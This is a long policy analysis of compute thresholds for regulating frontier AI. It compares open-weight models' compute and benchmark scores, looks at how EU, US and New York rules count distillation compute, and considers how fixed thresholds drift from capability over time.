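Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide better evidence of what lower compute can achieve, because outsiders can often estimate their training compute from published model sizes and token counts. The table combines compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The last column gives the time since a record-setting closed model first reached the same score, calculated from release dates in Epoch AI's list of frontier models.

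| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 8 |
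| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 6 or more |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | no estimate | 144.9 | 10 |

The first six models in the table fall between MIRI's ban and the European threshold. Every model in the table scores at least 14 points higher than GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and was above the European threshold.

The most striking case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored about the same as Grok 4 six and a half months later with roughly 86 times less compute. That ratio overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because Grok 4's compute is the least certain figure and xAI may have used its compute unusually inefficiently, as Shah argued it did with Grok 3. K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5, which scored slightly higher.

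Qwen 3.5 Flash is the smallest of the seven and may have been trained with too little compute to fall under MIRI's ban. It is Alibaba's hosted version of a model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. By the usual rule, pretraining such a model on up to about 55 trillion tokens takes less than 10^24 FLOP. Its predecessor of similar size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. If Alibaba trained the newer model similarly, that model reached roughly the level of Google's best model of March 2025 with a training run that MIRI would monitor but not ban.

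Compute estimates are scarcer for the open models of late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, so it is not a good example of a small training run. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-4.7 with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, but Epoch AI lists no figure for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. Either model would have passed 10^25 FLOP with little more than twice the compute of GLM-4.7, but reaching 10^26 would have required about 23 times as much.

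How far the newest open models trail depends on the test. Since January 2026, the best ones have lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's general index. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. Closed models had been improving faster than that, so a short lag in time meant a fairly large gap in capability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, where it was then the best open model.

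### Equal scores and unequal abilities

The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, and the frontier took about eleven months to rise by that much, so the "8 months" in the table could easily be 3 or 12. The intervals for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 overlap almost completely, so the scores show only that the two models were in the same class.

An index can also favour models that are good at the particular benchmarks they were tested on. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone* include scores for only about seven of the 38 benchmarks per model. The statistical method fills the gaps by assuming that a model's abilities rise together, which is reasonable for a broadly trained model but a poor assumption for a student distilled mainly on mathematics and code. If evaluators had tested the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1 only on mathematics, the method would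 have ranked it far above GPT-4o, despite its weak programming.

Developers' own comparisons deserve the most suspicion. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Kimi K3's wins in the benchmark results that Moonshot, its developer, published. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these wins are weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks it left out.

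The best evidence that equal scores can mislead comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2 on two kinds of cyber task. On short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On long exercises that require an agent to work through a whole simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older than GLM-5.2. Neither set of tasks belongs to GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, so the gap is more likely to reflect a real difference in how well the model sustains long work than tuning to public benchmarks. That would fit the accumulating errors that Song and Zheng describe in distilled students. However, AISI didn't establish the cause of the gap, or that Z.ai had distilled the model.

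Measuring GLM-5.2 on the shorter tasks for an agreement would make it look closer to the frontier than it is in the work that matters most to a serious attacker. But a gap of seven months instead of four is still small, and it doesn't support the view that open models merely imitate the style of better ones.

### How much compute the test allows

A model's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use on a task, usually measured by the number of tokens it processes. In the Qwen comparison, one model processed seven times as many tokens as another. AISI's *More compute, more capability* studied this effect by running the same frontier models with compute limits from low to very high, on tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other fields.

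About 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. No model solved one long exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the evaluators allowed at least 30 million tokens, so with a smaller budget, strong and weak models would all have scored zero.

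The institute also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For cyber tasks at the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The same increase raised another recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The weaker model with the large budget could therefore handle longer tasks than the frontier model with the small one, so how the two rank can depend on the budget each is given.

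This affects small models in two opposite ways. A small model may match a larger one's score only because it used many more tokens, so it would be less capable with the same number of tokens. But a small model needs less compute for each token. At about two operations per parameter, a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token can process about seven tokens with the compute that Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion, needs for one. The smaller model needs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, less than a millionth of the compute used to train its predecessor. These estimates leave out the extra compute needed to handle very long texts. They support Scher's argument that a criminal would have enough compute to let a small model run longer.

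It is less clear whether a small model can make good use of the extra tokens. AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, but it didn't compare small and large models released at the same time. The gains were greatest on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recover it by thinking longer, so extra computation is more likely to close the gap in hacking than in fields that require a lot of knowledge.

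An authority could also clear dangerous models that the compute threshold had caught if it tested their capabilities with too small a token budget. AISI's fitted trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An authority that kept using the smaller budget would therefore underestimate new models by more each year.

### Results on hazardous capabilities

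General scores matter to an agreement mainly as a sign of dangerous abilities, and evaluators now test open models for those abilities directly. CAISI, the United States government's centre for AI testing, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's estimate of a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

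A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. This finding is more useful to an agreement than the model's place on an index, because it describes something a criminal could do with the model even if better models exist.

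These results cover only the leading open models' cybersecurity skills and don't show that a model the size of Qwen 3.5 Flash could do the same. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' general performance within a year. If that also held for cyber skills, models that small would match GLM-5.3 in 2027. But general benchmarks are a weak basis for that forecast, given how differently GLM-5.2 did on short and long tasks.

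### True misses and apparent ones

A list that uses the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models would miss the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute. These are true misses, because the models' scores don't depend on a narrow skill or a favourable comparison, and the compute figure comes from the developer. The list would probably miss GPT-5 too, if Epoch AI's compute estimate is anywhere near right. None of these models is known to fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

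Whether the open models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP have reached frontier capability depends on how the agreement defines its tier. The European tier's standard moves with the frontier, so models three to eight months behind would often fall short of it. Most of the models that a 10^25 threshold leaves out would then be outside the tier as well. If a tier instead began at a fixed score of 142, roughly the level of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, it would include every model in the table except gpt-oss-120b. Of the five models with compute estimates, a threshold of 10^25 would have caught none and a threshold of 10^24 would have caught all.

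Qwen 3.5 Flash would probably have escaped even that, but it is a doubtful example of a dangerous model being missed. MIRI doesn't regard the frontier models of 2025 as dangerous in the relevant sense, and the evidence of this model's capability is a general score with a wide margin of error. Its developer would also still have needed approval under the draft, because the training run was far above 10^22. The smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is an even weaker example, because skill in competition mathematics alone isn't frontier capability.

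GLM-5.3 is the hardest model to classify. The evidence of dangerous ability is more concrete for it than for any other open model here, but we have no figure for its training compute, so we cannot tell whether a threshold of 10^25 would have covered it.

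## Whose compute counts when a model is distilled?

Epoch AI's compute estimates, including those for the open models above, add a model's pretraining and post-training compute. They leave out the compute that other models used to write its training data, and the compute used to train those other models. For a distilled model, the omitted amounts can be far larger than the estimate. An agreement has to specify whether to count them, and the choice can move the same student model from far below a threshold to far above it.

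### Three totals for one student

Suppose a company trained a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A student model then trains with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on text that the teacher generated using 10^24 FLOP. These amounts are plausible. With 10^24 FLOP, a teacher that uses 500 billion parameters per token could generate about a trillion tokens. With 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a student with 100 billion parameters could train on five trillion tokens.

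| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 × 10^24 | yes | no | no |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 4 × 10^24 | yes | no | no |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 2.04 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |

Counting the teacher's outputs doesn't change the result here, but it would if the developer discarded most of them. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, the teacher would need 10^25 FLOP to produce the same amount of training text, and the second total would rise to 1.3 × 10^25. Outputs also take more compute when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, because the teacher has to process every token that the student trains on. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this took more than three times as much compute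 as training the student. When the teacher only writes text, the compute needed is often modest. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model that learned partly from GPT-4o's text, took about 25% of its pretraining compute budget, and considers that a relatively extreme case.

Including the teacher's training has by far the largest effect on the total, but it doesn't give the most accurate measure of the student's capability. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, so 2.04 × 10^26 FLOP is too high. The lower figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is too low, because an ordinary training run of that size would probably produce a weaker model than the student.

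Including the teacher also means counting the same training run once for each student. If the teacher had 20 students, their totals would add up to more than 4 × 10^27 FLOP. An authority could instead divide the teacher's compute among them, which would give each student 10^25 FLOP and bring our student's total to 1.4 × 10^25. But then a company could lower every student's total by training more students. If anyone can download the teacher, nobody can count its students. The teacher may also have had teachers, so the rule would need to specify how many generations to include.

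### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed rules on this point. A provider should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the training data include synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it counts, even for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

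Training the teacher doesn't count, and neither does training a reward model, which scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student's total in the example is therefore 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would cross the European threshold only if the developer discarded most of the teacher's text.

Developers can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This is sensible for developers who train on web pages, but it creates a loophole. A developer that spent 10^25 FLOP generating synthetic data could publish the data before training and apparently reduce its total from 1.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^24. The main deterrent is that its competitors could then use the data too.

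The guidelines treat copied parameters differently from copied outputs. If a developer starts with existing parameters, the compute used to train them counts. DistilBERT started with half of its teacher's layers, so on a natural reading BERT's training would count towards DistilBERT's total. If the developers had started from random parameters and used only BERT's output probabilities, BERT's training would not have counted.

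A more recent example is the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. If Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter version, that training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, all of which counts. DeepSeek's distillation added at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the worked solutions took 5,000 chip-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at an H100's peak speed. R1's training, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, doesn't count. Including it would bring the total to roughly 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold. Counting the teacher makes the biggest difference when the teacher's training compute is near or above the threshold.

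### Modified models and other people's teachers

A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. DeepSeek's distillation used less than 0.1% of the compute that went into the Qwen model.

An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would also have made a company responsible if the original training and its own modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided that it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The final guidelines omit this rule. Suppose that one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another uses 2 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company used less than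 a third of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't be the provider of the modified model.

The draft also covered developers that buy text from another company's model. Such a developer often doesn't know how large the model is or how many samples the company discarded, so it can't calculate the compute used to generate the text. The draft would have let it use a reasonable estimate and document the method. The final guidelines have no special provision for this case, and their 30% margin of error may be too tight for a developer guessing the size of a closed model.

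The rules may be stricter when a company distils its own model. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops downstream of one large pretraining run as the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. So a company might have the same duties for a student of its own systemic-risk model as for the teacher, however little compute the student took. A student with a large pretraining run of its own would presumably be a new model, but the guidelines don't say so explicitly for distillation.

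### What American rules count

The revoked executive order used the simplest method. According to Epoch AI, it added pretraining and post-training compute and left out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Our student model would therefore have counted as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^26.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications as well as for the original training run. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

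A bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July uses almost the same definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications to "a preceding foundation model". All the compute used to train a frontier model would therefore count toward a slightly fine-tuned copy of it, but not toward a student trained on its outputs.

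The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A lawyer could argue that generating the training text counts as part of the training run's compute, but that would raise our student model's total only to 4 × 10^24.

Most of the bill's risk-management duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a company must publish a safety framework that covers each of its frontier models. It could leave out a distilled student, even one nearly as capable as its teacher, because the student wouldn't be a frontier model. The regulator couldn't lower the compute threshold to cover small students, because the bill only lets it raise the threshold.

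| Rules | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training | Student's total (FLOP) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (revoked) | don't count | doesn't count | 3 × 10^24 | no |
| European guidelines | count unless public | doesn't count | 4 × 10^24 | not presumed |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | unclear | doesn't count | 3 or 4 × 10^24 | no |

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature briefly took a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which both chambers passed in June 2025, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million. The act could therefore classify a student as a frontier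 model because of its teacher, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total.

An earlier New York State Senate text put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead, so a student model that cost a few hundred dollars to train could have counted as a frontier model.

The later version had the opposite weakness. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the teacher in our example would have cost $140 million to train and would have qualified as a frontier model. The student would not have qualified, because it would have cost about $2 million, which is below the $5 million limit. At that price, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the amount grows as computing becomes cheaper. The Act also counted only the cost of the final training run, so a developer could have spent any sum on generating the teacher's outputs without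 bringing the student closer to the limit.

The Act narrowed the clause further by applying its duties only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's frontier model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to the leading companies' own student models, and not to models from low-cost imitators, who are harder for an authority to find.

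The definition of distillation covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A student as large as its teacher would have fallen outside the definition, and perhaps so would a student trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge. Deciding whether the two models had similar capabilities would have required testing the student, although a listing rule is meant to determine which models to test.

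The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. A developer could have kept a small model outside the clause by distilling a large model into a medium-sized one and then distilling that into the small one. Developers already have a technical reason to distil in stages, because it reduces the capacity gap between teacher and student.

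### Why New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the Act's text. Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It uses compute alone to determine whether a foundation model is a frontier model, with the same threshold as in California, and drops the distillation clause and both cost conditions for models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the test for a large developer now depends on annual revenue above $500 million, as in California.

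The amendment's ten legislative findings are mostly about transparency, incident reporting and catastrophic risk, and none mentions the old clause or distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes the governor's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". This could apply to the distillation clause, but the quoted passage doesn't mention it.

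The clause most likely disappeared because New York adopted California's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The public record contains no finding that the clause was unworkable, and regulators never had a chance to apply it.

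### Listing a student because of its teacher

An agreement could revive the idea and presume that a student belongs in its teacher's tier. Such a rule can cover a dangerous student however little compute the student needed, so efficiency gains don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. It also uses information available before training ends, since a developer knows which teacher it plans to use.

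A student would be covered only if its teacher were on the right list, though. New York's 2025 definition would not have covered students of most Claude models released in 2026, because those teachers were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. An agreement can avoid this problem by basing the rule on the capability list, so that any model distilled from a teacher that tests have placed in a dangerous tier would need its own test, however much compute either model used.

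This would produce many false alarms. Some students are too small to learn most of their teacher's skills, and a company might distil a powerful model only to sort customer complaints. Capability tests can clear such models, but each test uses some of the authority's capacity. Legislators have usually responded by setting a minimum below which the rule doesn't apply. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. That is ten times the compute of our student. A minimum set in FLOP or dollars has the same weakness as the compute threshold, but at a lower level.

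Setting a minimum amount of teacher-written text works no better. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to train R1's students. If the Qwen model had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, the new examples were 0.02% of its training text. A 1% minimum would miss this, the best-known case of reasoning distillation, while a minimum of 4 billion tokens would cover it but might also cover nearly every new language model. If one token in a thousand on the public web came from chatbots, a developer who took 10 trillion tokens from the web would have 10 billion chatbot-written tokens without using a teacher.

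A more sensible test is how the developer obtained the text. The rule could apply if the developer ran the teacher model itself, paid for access to it, or knowingly used a dataset that someone else had generated with it. Ordinary web pages would be exempt even if they contained some chatbot text. Developers could exploit this exemption by having a third party post the teacher's answers online and then collecting them as ordinary web data, so the rule would also need to cover public datasets whose description names the teacher.

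The rule depends on records that an inspector can't reconstruct from the chips used to train the student. A cloud company wouldn't normally know who wrote a customer's training text, and the teacher may have produced its outputs months earlier in another company's data centre. Developers often keep distillation secret, and one who used a teacher without permission has even more reason to hide it. An agreement would therefore also need measures against unauthorised distillation.

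### What a treaty declaration would have to contain

Given these difficulties, a compute list could reasonably count the student's training and the teacher's outputs, and use the teacher's identity as a separate reason for a test. Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would have much the same effect as the second rule, but it would make the total less useful as a measure of the training run. For each model, a declaration would need at least:

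- the compute used to train the student, including any existing parameters it started from, with the name and version of the model they came from;
- the name, version and owner of each teacher, and whether the developer had its parameters, its probabilities, its written reasoning or only its answers;
- the number of tokens each teacher processed and generated for the student, including discarded samples, and how the developer estimated them;
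- the source of every dataset that the developer bought or downloaded and knew to contain model-written text, including public ones;
- the training compute of each teacher, if known, as a separate figure.

The teacher's owner would file its own declaration with the authority, giving the model's parameters used per token, training compute and tier. The authority could then calculate what the Commission's draft left to estimates. Suppose a student's developer reports a trillion tokens generated by a closed model whose size it doesn't know. If the owner has confidentially reported 500 billion parameters per token, the authority can calculate the compute used to generate them as 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the teacher's size to the student's developer.

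Inspectors could also compare the declared number of tokens with the owner's customer records, and they should require both companies to keep the underlying data for some years. That check wouldn't work for an open-weight teacher running on private chips, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's files, interviews with staff, and records of other chips the developer had used before the training run began.

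## How quickly do the two lists drift apart?

Even if complete declarations gave the authority an accurate compute figure for every run, the compute list and the capability list would drift apart, because the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling while the negotiated threshold stayed fixed. How quickly they drift apart depends mainly on how far above the threshold a capability's required compute starts and how fast it falls.

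### The time until a capability falls below the threshold

As before, a capability that first takes F₀ FLOP takes F₀ / r^t after t years if its required compute falls by a factor r each year. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the time until a run at the threshold is large enough:

t = log(F₀ / T) / log r

After that, a developer can reach the capability without crossing the threshold. The table shows how many years this takes for a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP. The last column uses the level below which MIRI's draft would let developers train without telling anyone.

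| Yearly fall in required compute | T = 10^25 | T = 10^24 | T = 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Because of the logarithms, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds the same amount of time, about two years at 3× per year and seven months at 60×. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, choosing 10× instead of 3× moves the date by 13 months, but choosing 20× instead of 10× moves it by only three.

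GPT-5 allows a rough check of the formula. If training it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed to match it should fall below 10^25 FLOP after about ten months if the requirement shrinks 10× a year, or five and a half months at 60×. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score less than six months later with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That favours the faster rates, although Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower and both scores have wide margins of error.

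The formula treats F₀ as the least compute that could have produced the capability at the start. At best, we know how much the first developer used, which may be far more if its methods were inefficient. That figure may also be wrong. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on its confidence. At 10× a year, errors of those sizes would move the predicted date by about six months, a year or a year and a half in either direction.

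The formula also assumes that r is constant over time and the same for every capability and run size. Over several years, this is the weakest assumption, because AI progress has sped up and some methods help large runs more than small ones. Over a year or less, uncertainty about F₀ is probably the bigger problem.

The rule itself could change r. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers a reason besides saving money to use less compute. The effect is probably small for duties as light as filing a notice, but a ban on large runs would give every ambitious developer a strong reason to look for efficient methods.

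Finally, the formula gives the date when somebody could first train a dangerous model below the threshold. It may be some time before anyone does, and by then the capability may be less dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold must fall. If society learns to manage the risks of a given capability, for example, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

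### Errors in both directions

A fixed threshold also catches more ordinary models over time, because developers spend more on training and chips get cheaper. According to figures Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. More companies can therefore afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but cheaper chips don't make such a run more dangerous.

Whether these extra models are false alarms depends on the capability list. If the tier follows the frontier, as in the European Union, many of them are. GPT-4 led the field in 2023 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a model trained with that much compute is now unremarkable unless its developer used the compute unusually well. If the tier starts at a fixed level of danger, general-purpose models above the threshold become more likely to belong in it as methods improve. The false alarms are then mostly badly trained models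 and narrow ones, such as video generators. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of each year. Their median was 45 for 2025, 77 for 2026 and 165 for 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), with more models added each year than the year before. They also expected 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training run to date, only about 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year.

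Epoch AI's model-by-model count, which runs to about the middle of 2025, is consistent with the start of this forecast. It contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The total was therefore probably between 33 and 55, which fits the forecast of 45 for the end of the year. The count stops too early to test the forecast for 2026, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models in all of 2026.

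Forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are less reliable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. The main projection assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. Since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the low scenario now looks more plausible.

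A treaty authority would probably have more models to deal with than these counts include. Epoch AI treats all the versions built on one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. Its projections also cover only models that are notable for their performance, influence or use. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 were notable. Lowering a threshold to that level would have brought in hundreds of models at once.

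The European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, there would be about two models per staff member at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028. Not every model needs a full evaluation every year, and providers do much of the testing themselves. But the more time officials spend on harmless models, the less they have to look for dangerous ones that the threshold missed.

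### Raising or lowering the threshold

Rising counts create pressure to raise thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying that it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

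If the tier is meant to hold the most advanced models, and those models use more compute each year, the threshold should rise too. Heim and Koessler interpret the AI Act this way. But compute has recently become a worse guide to which models are at the frontier. Sacks's comparison assumes that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP, which doesn't fit Anthropic's disclosure. A European threshold of 10^26 FLOP would release most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption.

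An agreement meant both to track the frontier and to guard against a fixed danger needs two thresholds, because the first must rise each year while the second must fall. For example, both might start at 10^25 FLOP, with the frontier threshold rising 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's projection for the largest runs, and the danger threshold falling tenfold a year. After two years, they would be 2.1 × 10^26 and 10^23 FLOP, a difference of more than 2,000-fold.

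Heim and Koessler describe a related dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs become dangerous, but also to raise it, because more startups and universities can train capable models and regulating them all is expensive. That expense is no evidence that the newly exempt models are safe, so a regulator who raises the threshold because of it is giving up some safety for a smaller workload.

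In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP very cautious, because the frontier was then between 10^25 and 10^26. If the compute required for a given capability has fallen tenfold a year since then, by mid-2026 a training run in the cautious range could match a model that would have taken 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in 2024. Heim and Koessler placed such models above the 2024 frontier and considered them the most important to catch. Even if required compute has fallen only threefold a year, a run in the cautious range would roughly match the 2024 frontier.

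### What the test results can't show

An authority that tests only runs above the threshold can't tell how many dangerous models it misses or reliably measure efficiency gains from its own records. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the compute required for some dangerous capability starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls tenfold a year.

| Years after the capability first appears | Actual required compute (FLOP) | Smallest possible run in the test records (FLOP) |
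|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 10^25 |

The records would show rapid progress in the first year and none afterwards. An official who fitted a trend to them could conclude that efficiency gains had stopped and that the threshold could safely stay where it was, just as dangerous models began to fall below it.

If the smallest models on the compute list start to test as dangerous, models trained with slightly less compute probably are too. But these results don't show how far below the threshold the danger extends, and developers may stay just below the threshold to avoid the test, which would leave the most informative models out of the records. An authority therefore needs evidence from below the threshold, for instance by testing a sample of smaller models.

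Public data only partly fill the gap. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. This can hide the models that matter here, because a small run with unusually good results gets too high an estimate. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The method would have put Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. Epoch AI knows about the problem and didn't use the method for reasoning models or some later models, but its estimates for those are mostly speculative.

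### How much warning large runs give

The best defence of a threshold that misses small runs is that a large run will usually have reached the same capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, base this argument on two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the largest developers' models also improve.

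In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz model a developer's performance as depending only on its investment and on methods and chip prices that are the same for everyone. Progress then raises everyone's performance without changing their ranking. By the time a small company reaches a dangerous capability, the largest developer has already had it for some time and moved on to something more advanced. Heim and Pilz call the interval between the two developers reaching the capability the "critical period", during which governments can prepare.

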